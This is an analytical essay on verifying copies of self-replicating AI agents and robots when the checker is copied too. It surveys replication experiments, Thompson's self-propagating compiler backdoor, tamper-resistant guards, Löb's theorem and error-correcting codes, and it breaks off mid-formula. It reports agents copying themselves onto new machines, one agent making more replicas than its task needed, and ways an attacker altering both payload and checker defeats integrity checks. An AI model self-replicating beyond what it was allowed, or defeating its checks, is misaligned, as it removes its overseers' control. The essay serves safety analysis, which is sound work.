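# Integrity checking for self-copying AI systems when the checker is also copied

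## What a self-copying AI system copies, and what checking a copy means

A self-copying AI system makes working copies of itself, or takes part in making them, with or without anyone's permission. Computers copy files easily and almost always exactly, and engineers have had good ways to check files for decades. But a self-copying system may carry the code that checks its copies. Every copy then receives that code too, and one fault can damage both the system and its check, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Living cells have the same arrangement, since the genes for the enzymes that repair DNA are themselves made of DNA.

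A checker here is whatever decides whether a copy is acceptable. It can be a piece of code, a circuit, an enzyme, another model or a person. A copied checker is one that is part of the copy. How much it can establish depends on what the system copies and on what "a good copy" means. Researchers have used that phrase to mean several different things.

### The parts of a copy

An agent built on a language model needs weights, a scaffold and a runtime to work. The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns input into output, and they make up nearly all of the agent's size. The scaffold (sometimes called a "harness") consists of the prompts, tools and ordinary code that let the model act as an agent. The prompts are short, plain text that a person or the agent can edit in seconds. The runtime is the software that loads the weights onto a machine's processors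 and produces answers.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) lists in unusual detail what its agent had to move: a folder holding the weights, the scripts that start the model, a start-up program, a list of required software packages, and the source files for the prompt, tools, main loop and memory. The researchers deliberately left some necessary packages off the list, so each agent had to identify and install them, and the runtime on the new machine was partly rebuilt rather than copied.

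*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which agents transferred the weights in full but each replica ended up with its own start-up scripts and configuration format. Different hardware also needs different runtime software. A check that requires everything to match would therefore reject healthy copies on different machines, so somebody has to decide which parts must match exactly.

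The source of a copy's weights also matters. In most of the successful Palisade runs, the agent copied the weights from the machine it was running on. In a smaller share, it downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public library of models. Direct copying passes any fault in the parent's weights to the child. Downloading avoids this, but every child that downloads will share any faults in the public file.

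An agent also does not always copy its own model. Proprietary models such as Claude and GPT run on their developers' servers, and an agent using one cannot reach its own weights. Air and colleagues had those models install the weights of Qwen, an open-weight family from Alibaba, so comparing the copy with the model that installed it would have made no sense.

A robot that builds robots consists of a controller (the computer and program that direct it), a blueprint (the description it builds from) and a body. This division follows John von Neumann, the mathematician who asked in the late 1940s whether a machine could reproduce itself. In his design, the machine uses the blueprint twice, first as instructions for building the new body and then as data that it copies, without interpreting it, for the offspring.

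Whether later robots inherit a fault therefore depends on which part it is in. A bad weld usually isn't passed on, because the next robot is built from the blueprint. A wrong measurement in the blueprint goes into every descendant. A body fault can also be passed on if it affects building. For example, a miscalibrated arm may build another miscalibrated arm from a perfect blueprint. Robots that copy themselves this completely are still mostly theoretical, but their controllers are software, which a robot can copy as easily as an agent copies its scaffold.

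### Authorised and unauthorised copying

Nearly all copying of AI systems is authorised and routine. A company that serves a chatbot loads the same weights onto many machines and starts more replicas when traffic rises. A manufacturer sends a new controller to a whole fleet of vehicles or warehouse robots overnight. In both cases the operator keeps the original, has a list of the copies and can withdraw a bad one.

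Ordinary serving becomes self-copying when an agent takes over part of the operator's job. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave agents a service to run on a cluster of machines and asked them to keep its response time below 50 milliseconds as demand changed. The agents added replicas with the cluster's own scaling command, so the cluster software did the actual copying. The researchers were concerned about agents making too many replicas. In ten trials each, agents using Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct and Claude Sonnet 4 always succeeded in replicating, but the Qwen agent made more replicas than the task needed every time and the Claude agent never did. Whether the operator wanted a replica is a separate question from whether it is an accurate copy.

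When a system copies itself without authorisation, no operator manages the copying, and there may be nobody who has a list of the copies or a trustworthy original to compare them with. Any checking must then rely on something the copies carry or can reach, such as a public download page.

### What the replication studies counted as a copy

Pan and colleagues define self-replication as creating a running, separate copy with "the same functionality" as the original, but their test was much weaker. A trial succeeded if two processes, the model server and the agent program, were running on the new machine and the agent responded to a greeting from the tester. By that standard, 11 of 32 systems replicated at least once in ten trials. Almost any chat model can respond to a greeting, including one much smaller than the original, so the test shows that a system is running but gives very little evidence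 that it matches the original.

*RepliBench* (2025), a set of 86 tasks by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides the ability to self-replicate into four domains: obtaining resources, extracting model weights, replicating onto new computers and staying on them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published the work, cautions that success on every component would not guarantee replication from end to end. One task, called Recursive Replication, is a harder test than a greeting because the agent must deploy a copy, which is then tested on the same task. It tests the copy's behaviour, specifically whether it can make another copy, which a line of copies needs in order to continue.

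Zhang and colleagues define a replica as a complete, functional copy with weights, application code and runtime. In the load-balancing trials, they counted replication as successful when the agent had started at least one new replica, and the task as complete when it had at least three replicas and the service had recovered. The benchmark *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) uses the loosest criterion. Its easiest task requires an agent only to duplicate its own code or program file in the current folder. In another task, a new process counts as success whether it runs a copy of the agent or a harmless command. A monitoring program records file paths and process numbers, which show where a copy is but not what it contains.

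Air and colleagues counted a copy as successful when it answered inference requests, meaning it returned an output when sent an input. This is stricter than counting copied files. In their runs with Claude Opus 4.5, the weights reached the new machine 32 times, the model server started 26 times, and a model answered 6 times.

They also followed copies of copies, which makes theirs the most relevant experiment here. The model was Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters (weights). Excluding runs in which the model refused, the original produced an answering replica in 9 of 47 attempts (19%). Its copies did so in 10 of 114 (9%), and copies of those copies in 6 of 94 (6%).

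Each generation in those figures faced a different target, so the difficulty changed along with the generation. The gap between 9% and 6% is also well within chance for groups of this size. The figures therefore don't support the conclusion that each generation is a little worse than its parent. To test for such a decline, researchers would need to give the original and a later copy the same task.

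The newest results come from Anthropic. Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can complete many of the individual steps but make mistakes when they string them together. GLM-5.2 (a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai) and stronger models completed the whole chain in simplified tests. Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 set up a working model on all eight simulated machines in four of five trials. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) reports that the model it spread had only 8 billion parameters, which would make this another case where the copier and the copy were different models. Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected in remarks that Nolan quotes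 that the researchers' own testing software had launched the programs and that the programs had explicit instructions to spread. This is a fair objection about how soon such systems might appear outside a laboratory, but it doesn't affect whether the copies were exact.

These studies provide little evidence about whether the copies were exact. Pan and colleagues' criterion for success does not include comparing the copied weights with the originals. Air and colleagues report no such comparison, the milestones in Zhang and colleagues' load-balancing trials concern replica numbers and service load, and Raizada and colleagues describe no check of file contents. The omission is reasonable in research on whether replication can happen at all. Common transfer tools already catch most corruption, and a badly damaged weight file will often fail to load or produce gibberish. Still, comparing the Palisade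 weights would have taken minutes and shown whether the third machine in a chain held the same model as the first.

### Four questions inside "is the copy good?"

The studies mostly answered one question, and there are at least four:

1. Does the copy run?
2. Is it bit-identical to the original, with every 0 and 1 the same?
3. Does it come from the right source?
4. Does it behave the same?

The usual way to check whether two files are identical is to compare their hashes, which are short values computed from the files. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing any bit of the file in practice gives a different one. Two people in different places can therefore check whether their 100-gigabyte files match by comparing 64 characters.

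A hash can verify a copy only if someone compares it with a reference value, meaning known-good data, or a known-good hash or measurement. The choice of reference value determines whether the check catches inherited corruption. If each copy uses its parent as the reference, a child that matches a corrupt parent passes the check, and the corruption continues undetected into later generations. If every copy uses the hash of the first original, the check catches the corruption in any generation, provided that the hash has survived intact. A reference value stored inside the copy is exposed to the same accidents and tampering as the rest of the copy.

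The program that computes and compares the hashes could itself be faulty. A second program can check it, and a third can check the second, but the sequence has to stop. It stops at the root of trust, the part of a system that everyone assumes is correct because nothing else in the system checks it. The root of trust may be a chip, a small program in permanent memory, or a person with a printed hash. If the checker is copied too and nothing outside the system helps with the check, the root of trust is copied along with everything else. The computer scientist Ken Thompson made this problem famous in 1984 with a compiler that passed a hidden change on to its later versions.

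Integrity means being unchanged from a stated reference, and authenticity means coming from the stated source. An exact copy of a counterfeit has integrity with respect to the counterfeit, but it is not authentic.

Reducing the precision of a model's weights is a common change that shows how all four questions differ. Suppose a developer releases a model with 16 bits for each weight, and someone converts it to 8 bits to fit it on a smaller machine. One simple method divides each weight by a fixed step, say 0.01, and rounds to the nearest whole number. A weight of 0.7312 becomes 73, which the runtime reads back as 0.73. A weight of 0.7268 also becomes 73, so nobody can recover the original file from the smaller one.

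The converted model runs, quite possibly on machines where the original would not. But it is not bit-identical, so its hash bears no resemblance to the original's, however close the two models are. A careful conversion and a malicious rewrite therefore fail a hash check in the same way.

Whether an 8-bit file comes from the right source depends on who converted it. If the developer converted it and published it with a digital signature, the file is authentic even though it differs from the first release. If a stranger converted it, the conversion may be faithful, but the developer never vouched for it. A suspicious user who has the original could repeat the conversion and compare the results, as long as the method gives the same output every time.

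The copy may or may not behave like the original. Each weight has moved by at most half a step, so the model may give the same answers to almost every question. But a language model writes by choosing one small piece of text after another, and where two choices were nearly tied, a tiny shift can change which one it picks, and the two texts then diverge. How many such differences a user should tolerate depends on what the model is for, and should be judged with behavioural tests.

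The Palisade experiment probably contains an example of this. The model's weights took up about 119 gigabytes for 122 billion parameters, or roughly 8 bits per parameter, while developers commonly release models of this kind at 16. The "original" in that experiment was therefore probably converted from a 16-bit release. If so, a checker that used that release as its reference would have rejected every copy, as well as the file they were copied from.

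Conversely, two agents with bit-identical weights can behave differently because their prompts or other parts of their scaffolds differ. Nolan reports that in the Anthropic study, small models left notes for later copies of themselves, and success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A hash of the weights would not detect these notes. A hash of the whole agent would correctly flag every new generation as altered, but would not help anyone decide whether the alteration was welcome.

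### Three causes of deviation

How well a check works depends on why copies differ from their reference, and the causes call for different defences.

Accidental error is the simplest case. A memory chip might flip a bit, a transfer might stop halfway, or an agent might install the wrong version of a package. Such errors occur regardless of their effects, so one that damages the weights has no particular tendency to damage the checker too. An accident can still damage both, and copying the checker makes this worse because every descendant inherits the broken check, but engineers can estimate the odds and add enough redundancy to make them small.

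Accidental errors and many generations are enough to produce selection among variants. If small differences between copies affect how many further copies each one makes, the variants that copy more will become more common, even though nobody planned it. A checker that rejects faulty copies slows copying down, so a copy whose broken checker accepts everything will, other things equal, leave more descendants than a copy whose checker works. Because selection spreads this fault even when it first arose at random, an estimate that treats errors as independent accidents will be too optimistic. None of the replication studies ran for enough generations to look for this effect, and the longest chain at Palisade had only three.

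Deliberate alteration means that an outsider, an employee or the system itself changes the copy to get a particular result. Probability estimates for accidental errors don't apply here, because whoever changes the weights may also change the checker and the reference value, and will do so if the check would otherwise catch the change. A plain hash stored beside the file protects well against a flipped bit but gives almost no protection against someone who can replace both the file and the hash.

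Deliberate alteration isn't always hostile. When a manufacturer repairs a fault in its robots' controllers, the new controller no longer matches the reference value, and a working checker should reject it until somebody updates that value. A system that accepts updates therefore needs a rule about who may change the reference, and if the copies store that rule, it can be corrupted or altered in all the ways the weights can.

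## The argument that a copied checker cannot vouch for its own copy

Suppose a copy of an AI system runs the checker that came with it, and the checker reports a match. The argument for giving that report no weight has three premises:

1. The checker is part of what the system copies.
2. Whatever can change the copied material can change the checker.
3. A changed checker can report success.

So a copy's passing its own check is no evidence that the copy is sound.

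The conclusion that a pass is no evidence of soundness doesn't follow from the premises, which show only that a faulty copy could pass. Many useful tests are fallible, and a pass is evidence whenever sound copies pass more often than faulty ones. The conclusion holds only if faulty copies pass about as often as sound ones. Whether they do depends on what caused the fault. In the most famous example, a programmer deliberately made faulty copies pass.

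### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, spoke about compilers in his lecture on receiving the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Compilers translate source code, which people write and read, into binary, which machines run and few people can read. Thompson gave the lecture in October 1983, according to *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023), and it appeared in print in 1984.

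Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) begins with the student pastime of writing programs that print exact copies of their own source code. Such a program can carry any amount of extra material, which it copies along with the rest.

He then turned to the C compiler, which is itself written in C, so an older version produces the binary of each new one. C programmers write unprintable characters as short codes, such as \n for a new line, and Thompson imagined adding \v for the vertical tab. The compiler's source has to state once that \v is character number 11. After that version has been compiled, programmers can remove the number from the source and define \v as \v. The old binary puts the 11 into the new binary, and the same happens with every later version, though the number is no longer in the source.

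A hidden alteration can survive in the same way. Thompson changed the compiler so that it mistranslated the Unix login program, which then accepted a password of his choosing as well as the user's own. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed the change, so he made the altered compiler insert it into later compilers too, then removed it from the source. After that, inspecting the source revealed nothing, and rebuilding the compiler from the clean source brought the alteration back, because the altered compiler did the rebuilding.

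All three premises hold here. The compiler was both the thing being copied and the tool people relied on to make a faithful copy, and Thompson had changed it so that the result would look right. He added that he could have altered any program that handles other programs, or even a processor's microcode, where a change would be still harder to find.

Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." This is too strong as practical advice, since nobody writes their own compiler, operating system and chips. The narrower lesson is that reading the source cannot establish what the binary does if somebody may have altered the tools that built it. Thompson had come across the idea in an Air Force critique of Multics, an earlier operating system, but could not find the reference. It was a 1974 report by Paul Karger and Roger Schell.

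For decades some readers were unsure whether Thompson had really done it. In *trusting trust code*, a message to a mailing list on Unix history, Garcia (2023) admitted always having wondered whether it was only a thought experiment. Garcia was replying to Russ Cox, who had just announced that he had published the code, with annotations, after Thompson sent it to him.

The web notes *Trusting Trust*, which draw on forum posts, also tell how the alteration came to light. Someone in another department noticed that the compiler's binary grew by one byte every time it compiled itself. The hidden code had a small bug, which lengthened a piece of text at each generation. The colleagues rebuilt the compiler from assembly language, a lower-level form of code, and so broke the chain without knowing that there was one. If the story is right, what gave the alteration away was a file size, a measurement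 in which the compiler had no part. (David A. Wheeler later turned comparison with an outside compiler into a systematic method, diverse double-compiling.)

AI coding agents that write their own next versions are a modern counterpart. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) examines three from recent research: the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent and Hyperagents. It tests whether someone could contaminate such agents by tampering with a benchmark, a set of test tasks. Some attempts succeeded and others failed. The benchmark is not part of the agent, so moving a check outside the copy helps only if an attacker can't reach the check there.

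### A checksum inside a self-replicating robot

Thompson's alteration was deliberate, but engineers who have thought about self-replicating robots have worried at least as much about accidents, because a robot that makes slightly inaccurate copies could evolve. To prevent this, Freitas and Merkle (2004) describe precautions in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, including a checksum function embedded in the replication program. A checksum is a short number computed from data, similar to a hash but simpler. In this design it works as an activation key. If the number is wrong, all further construction halts, or the machine tags itself for disposal or destroys itself. They describe the idea in only a few sentences and report no trial of it, but it is the clearest published example of a copied checker, and the three premises don't apply to it equally.

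The first premise holds by design, since every offspring receives the replication program and the checksum function is inside it.

The second premise is much weaker against accidents. If the checksum function and its reference value take up 1% of the program, a single random error has a 99% chance of falling elsewhere, where the working checker can catch it. If the error falls in the checker, the rest of the program is intact. One small error therefore can't both damage the rest of the program and stop the checker from detecting the damage, but a larger accident can. A failing memory chip may corrupt a long stretch of the program, and a faulty processor may make mistakes both when it copies the program and when it computes the checksum.

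As for the third premise, a damaged checker does harm only if it fails in a particular way. With an activation key, construction continues only if the numbers match, so a checker that crashes or miscalculates will usually halt a healthy robot, which is wasteful but safe. A faulty copy gets through only if the damage makes the checker skip the comparison or always report a match. A design that continues by default and stops only on an alarm would be much worse, because a checker that had stopped working would raise no alarm, just like one that had found no fault.

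None of this helps against somebody who rewrites the program on purpose and can install a new reference value to go with it.

Even a checksum that works perfectly misses some faults, such as a miscalibrated arm that builds more miscalibrated arms from a perfect blueprint. Freitas and Merkle quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, who compared inherited faults of this kind to prions, the misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold without any change in DNA. The blueprint's checksum is correct in every generation, and so is the report of success, because the check covers only the blueprint and not the arms.

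A check that tolerates small differences can also let errors build up. If a checker accepts any copy within 1% of its parent, fifty generations can each pass and leave the last one up to about 50% away from the original. Freitas and Merkle include a scheme by Luksha that separately measures a machine's distance from its parent and from the first machine in the line. Behavioural tests of AI models nearly always have some tolerance, unlike exact checksums.

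Freitas and Merkle would also like replicators to be brittle, so that small changes to the design reliably produce a machine that doesn't work. They think deliberately engineered machines tend to be brittle anyway, since nobody arrived at them through a long series of small workable changes. Brittleness removes faulty copies without a checker. Model weights unfortunately lack it, since a model still works after developers round every weight. A slightly damaged copy may well keep working too, and keep making copies.

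### What the premises amount to in numbers

The payload is everything in the copy except the checker. Let *p* be the probability that the payload is faulty, and *q* the probability that the checker fails to report a fault. If the two failures are independent, the probability of an undetected fault is *p* × *q*. If *p* and *q* are both 1 in 1,000, that is 1 in a million. A pass should therefore lower the owner's estimate of the chance of a fault from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in a million, so it is evidence that the payload is not faulty.

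Now suppose that some share *c* of payload faults have a cause that disables the checker as well. The probability of an undetected fault becomes *p* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*), which approaches *p* as *c* approaches 1. With *p* and *q* still at 1 in 1,000:

| Share of payload faults that also disable the checker | Probability of an undetected fault |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
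| 10% | about 1 in 9,900 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

Even a 1% share makes undetected faults eleven times as common. Improving the checker then helps little, because even a checker that never failed on its own would only bring the second row down to 1 in 100,000. Separating the checker from whatever damages the payload helps much more. In the last row a pass really is worthless, because the chance of a fault is the same after the check as before it.

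These figures are for a single copying, and *q* changes over many generations. Suppose each copying has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving the checker stuck on "pass". Descendants inherit the stuck checker, which then passes everything, including itself. After 1,000 generations, a line of copies has about a 9.5% chance of carrying a stuck checker, if nothing outside the line removes such copies. A new payload fault then has nearly a 1 in 10 chance of meeting a stuck checker, compared with 1 in 10,000 in the first generation. Independence at each step is therefore less reassuring for a long line of copies than for one copy, though a checker that works 90% of the time is still useful.

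Someone who deliberately alters the payload also chooses *c*, and a competent attacker who can reach both the payload and the checker will set it to 1. *p* is then the probability that such an attacker has altered the copy, and a pass does not lower it. The argument is therefore strong when the alteration is deliberate but weak when it is accidental.

The strong case depends on what someone can access. Someone who can replace the weights on a public download page but can't change the agent's scaffold doesn't satisfy the second premise, and an ordinary hash check in the scaffold would catch the replacement. The premise is most secure when one party produces the whole copy, as normally happens when an agent copies itself.

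In self-copying agents, unlike in Freitas and Merkle's robot, a fault in the payload can also affect the checker. In the Palisade experiments, replicas ended up with start-up scripts that differed from the original's. If an agent also writes its child's checker, a fault in the agent's weights may produce a bad checker even without an attacker. Copying the checker as fixed code, without rewriting it, avoids this problem. The replication studies include no figures on how often the problem would matter.

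### Programs that check themselves

Software companies have dealt with the strong case for decades, because a customer who wants to remove a program's copy protection has the whole program, including the protection, and can change any part of it. Chang and Atallah (2001), in *Protecting Software Code By Guards*, saw the usual weakness as a single point of failure, since even an elaborate licence check may end in one instruction that decides whether the program runs.

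Their remedy was a network of small pieces of code, called guards, spread through the program. Some guards compute checksums of other code while the program is running and respond if the result is wrong. Others overwrite altered code with a clean copy from elsewhere. Guards can also protect other guards. In a "guard cycle", each guard protects the next and the last protects the first, so an attacker has to disable every guard at the same time to defeat the cycle.

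Each guard must hold the expected hash of the code it protects, as *VirtSC* (2019) explains, and builders can compute that hash only once the program is in its final binary form. This looks circular when guards protect one another in a cycle. If guard A contains the hash of guard B, and B contains the hash of A, then filling in either hash changes the code that the other hash must match. Chang and Atallah report that they solved this problem, but leave out the solution for lack of space.

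The guards added little overhead. The researchers put 25 of them, averaging 76 bytes each, into the file-compression program gzip without enlarging its 172-kilobyte file, and they put 307 into another program. The second premise is still true of a guarded program, but acting on it takes a lot of work. The researchers claimed no more than that. They conceded that an attacker can succeed given enough time, but many developers only need a new product to resist attack while they are selling most of its copies.

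The University of Wisconsin's *Software Tamper Resistance Paper Appeared at ACSAC 2005* (2005) describes how researchers later defeated self-checks of this kind and others then partly restored them. The guards check one another, but they all depend on an operating system and a processor that they don't verify. Hardware roots of trust are meant to fill this gap. Work on software defenses also continues, and *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code* (2026) comes with proofs checked by Lean, a program for verifying mathematics.

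Guards are better suited to protecting commercial software than to checking self-copying systems. A software seller can count a few months' delay in tampering as a success. In a line of self-copying systems, the check has to hold in every generation, because a single altered copy that gets through can pass its alteration to all its descendants.

### Two results in logic that are easy to confuse with the argument

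Claims that no program can fully inspect itself, or that Gödel proved no system can verify itself, do not support the argument. The first is false, and Gödel's result concerns a different problem.

Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that a program can work with its own full text. This answers the worry that such a program would have to contain a description of itself, a description of that description, and so on without end. For any computable procedure *f* that turns one program into another, the theorem guarantees that some program *e* behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does. If *f* turns any program *x* into a program that prints the text of *x*, then *e* prints its own text. Other choices of *f* give programs that compute their own hashes, or do anything else computable with their own text.

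Such programs use one description twice, as von Neumann's machine did with its blueprint. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (Sayama and Nehaniv, 2024) points out that von Neumann also had another method, self-examination, in which the machine scans its own structure and builds the copy as it goes, with no separate description. A scan records the machine's current state, including any damage. A program that prints a stored description of how it ought to be may print a flawless text even after its running code has gone wrong. Kleene's theorem concerns the program as written and doesn't guarantee that the machine is still running it.

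In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use the theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code inside a virtual machine. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement. They judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", partly because the models have incomplete access to themselves. This limit is less of a problem for integrity checking, because an agent that can open its own weight file can hash it without interpreting the weights.

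A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving statements from them. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, from 1955, is more general. Let *T* be such a system and φ any statement. If *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true", then *T* already proves φ. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Gödel's theorem is the special case in which φ is a contradiction. If *T* proved its own consistency, it would also prove "if *T* proves a contradiction, then the contradiction is true", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove the contradiction itself. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can't trust itself about a statement unless it already has the answer.

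*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, in agents that build similar agents. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove in *T* that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same *T*. It can't list in advance everything the successor will do, so it needs a general guarantee that any action *T* proves safe is safe. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this only for actions that it already proves safe. The agent could approve a successor with a weaker system, one whose reliability *T* can prove, but that successor could approve only something weaker still, and the systems would keep getting weaker with each generation.

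The obstacle would arise even if the successor were an exact copy of its parent. A copied checker raises a different problem, because the copy may not be identical. Comparing hashes to check for differences doesn't require a proof that *T* is reliable. Solving either problem would not solve the other.

Some replies to the obstacle change the logic. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds a notion of assertibility, roughly what a reasoner is entitled to affirm, and builds systems that can affirm their own reliability in that sense. Self-modifying AI is a harder case, because an agent has to endorse every judgement its successor might ever make. Weaver suggests letting the successor think but not act, which for a machine could mean limiting which parts of its own code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024)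 shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves, and offers two that remain consistent.

The forum post *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* proposes, more simply, that an agent should trust its logic from outside that logic, and trust other agents' proofs in the same way. A commenter objected, apparently correctly, that this only creates a new system, which trusts the old one but still does not trust itself.

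Logical induction uses probability instead of proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements the way a market sets prices, and revises them every day. No efficient trading strategy can be allowed to make unlimited profits from those prices while risking only a limited loss. Such a reasoner comes to rely on a source of claims based on the source's track record. The shorter paper *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who would start to believe Srinivasa Ramanujan's new unproved results before he could check them, once he had verified enough earlier ones.

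The same method gives a form of self-trust. Roughly, if the reasoner learns that it will give φ a probability above *p* tomorrow, it gives φ a probability of at least about *p* today. In symbols, P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*. The exact theorem allows only approximate access to tomorrow's probabilities, because with exact access a sentence such as "tomorrow's probability for this sentence will be below *p*" would be a counterexample.

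This is a real advance on Löb's all-or-nothing result, but it is far from usable. The guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and the algorithm is inefficient and makes no decisions. The theorem also doesn't cover a copy with a flipped bit, because "tomorrow's reasoner" is by definition the same algorithm executed correctly.

Research on the question continues. The page *Abram Demski*, from the research training programme MATS, describes a project that represents human scientific progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and examines when one should trust the other. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes from Daily Alignment, starts from a 2025 theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport on when agents will preserve their own design. According to the notes' calculation, if an agent slightly mispredicts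 its future self's choices, the error carries through to the result without growing, but it must shrink to zero with learning for the design to last.

Löb's theorem can also give copies grounds to cooperate. In one line of game theory, two programs read each other's source code before choosing whether to cooperate, and each cooperates if it can find a proof that the other will. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length to show that two copies of such a program find the proof and cooperate if the limit is high enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. The result assumes that each program reads the code the other is actually running.

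## Error-correcting codes against accidental changes

A copied checker is most effective against accidental changes, and engineers' standard tool for those is the error-correcting code. Such a code adds bits calculated from the data so that a simple procedure can detect damage and often repair it. The crudest version stores everything three times and takes a majority vote on each bit, which works well but triples the size of the file.

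*Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950) described ways to correct errors with much less redundancy. Bell Laboratories had built two computers with 8,900 relays, and two or three relays failed every day. The machines detected these failures, so they didn't give wrong answers, but a failure often halted a computation while they were running unattended at night or at weekends. Hamming wanted machines that could correct an error and continue.

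### Hamming distance and a correction worked by hand

The Hamming distance between two strings of bits is the number of positions in which they differ. For example, the distance between 0111100 and 0101010 is 3. A code allows only some strings, called codewords, and the number of errors it can detect or correct depends on *d*, the smallest distance between any two codewords.

Any two codewords differ in at least *d* positions, so between 1 and *d* − 1 errors can't turn one codeword into another, and the decoder can detect them. To correct errors, the decoder picks the codeword that differs from the received string in the fewest positions. After *e* errors, the string differs from the original codeword in *e* positions and from every other codeword in at least *d* − *e*. The decoder therefore picks the original whenever *e* is less than *d* − *e*, which means the code can correct up to (*d*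 − 1)/2 errors, rounded down.

Designers can trade correction for detection. A code with *d* = 5 can correct two errors, correct one and detect up to three, or detect up to four without correcting any.

The Hamming (7,4) code puts four data bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit string. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits, each chosen to make the number of 1s in a group of positions even:

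| Check | Check bit | Positions in the group |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| Second | 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| Third | 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

In Hamming's example, the data 1100 become 0111100, and then the fifth bit flips, leaving 0111000. The first group now contains a single 1, so its check fails. The second group contains two and passes, and the third contains one and fails. Writing 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, with the third check on the left, gives 101, which is 5 in binary. The decoder flips the fifth bit back. This works because each position belongs to a different combination of groups, and the pattern of failures gives the number of the flipped position.

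Now suppose the sixth bit had flipped as well, leaving 0111010. The first two checks fail and the third passes, which gives 011, or 3. The decoder flips the third bit and produces 0101010, the codeword for 0010. All three checks now pass, but three of the four data bits are wrong. Every string that isn't a codeword is one bit flip away from a codeword, so this decoder always produces a codeword, even when it is the wrong one.

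Adding an eighth bit that makes the total number of 1s even raises *d* to 4. The decoder can then correct one error, and can detect two errors but not correct them. Server memory commonly uses a longer code of this kind, with 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data.

Damage often affects a run of neighboring bits, for instance when part of a memory chip fails. Reed-Solomon codes handle this by treating a group of bits, usually an eight-bit byte, as a single symbol. A version common in spacecraft adds 32 check bytes to every 223 bytes of data and can repair up to 16 damaged bytes in each block, no matter how many bits in each byte are wrong.

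Engineers also nest one code inside another. A spacecraft may apply a Reed-Solomon code first and then a second code suited to scattered errors. The receiver decodes the second code first. When that decoding fails, it tends to leave a short run of errors, which the Reed-Solomon code can correct. More layers can reduce the error rate further, but they use more memory.

### Codes to keep lunar machines from evolving

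*To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) proposes error-correcting codes for machines that would build copies of themselves from lunar materials. If each machine made two offspring per generation, thirteen generations would produce about two million machines. The designers want to prevent copying errors in the machines' programs because these errors could supply the variation that evolution needs.

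An error rate of 10⁻⁹ per bit (one wrong bit in a billion) has been described as routine in space systems, and 10⁻¹⁵ as desirable. The stricter target allows for a population of up to a million machines, since 10⁻¹⁵ multiplied by a million is 10⁻⁹.

The codes are one of several layers of protection. Each machine would also hold several copies of its program, perhaps five, like the five computers on the Space Shuttle. A counter could limit the number of generations. The machines' neural networks would have fixed weights so they couldn't learn new behaviour, although Ellery and Eiben admit that analogue circuits may need some adjustment to compensate for manufacturing variations. The machines would also depend on salt shipped from Earth and metals mined centrally at the lunar south pole, and operators could cut off either supply. Ellery and Eiben also considered building every machine in one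 central factory, but rejected the idea because it would give up most of the benefit of self-replication.

The checker is copied here too, because each machine builds the decoder for its offspring. Ellery and Eiben therefore insist on simple decoding circuits, and they cite a design that would need 514 artificial neurons. The supplies of salt and metal are not copied, so an operator could still cut them off if every decoder had failed. Control over these supplies is therefore a more valuable safeguard than another layer of coding, at least on the Moon, where salt is scarce.

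Ellery and Eiben think that some divergence is inevitable in a growing population and that the proposed error-correcting codes may have "slowed evolution rather than halted it". They also warn that partial control could be more dangerous than none, because it gives an illusion of control.

### What the target rates would mean for a large model

If errors strike bits independently at a rate *R*, each bit survives copying with probability 1 − *R*. All *L* bits survive with probability (1 − *R*)^*L*, which is very close to

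*F* = e^(−*RL*)

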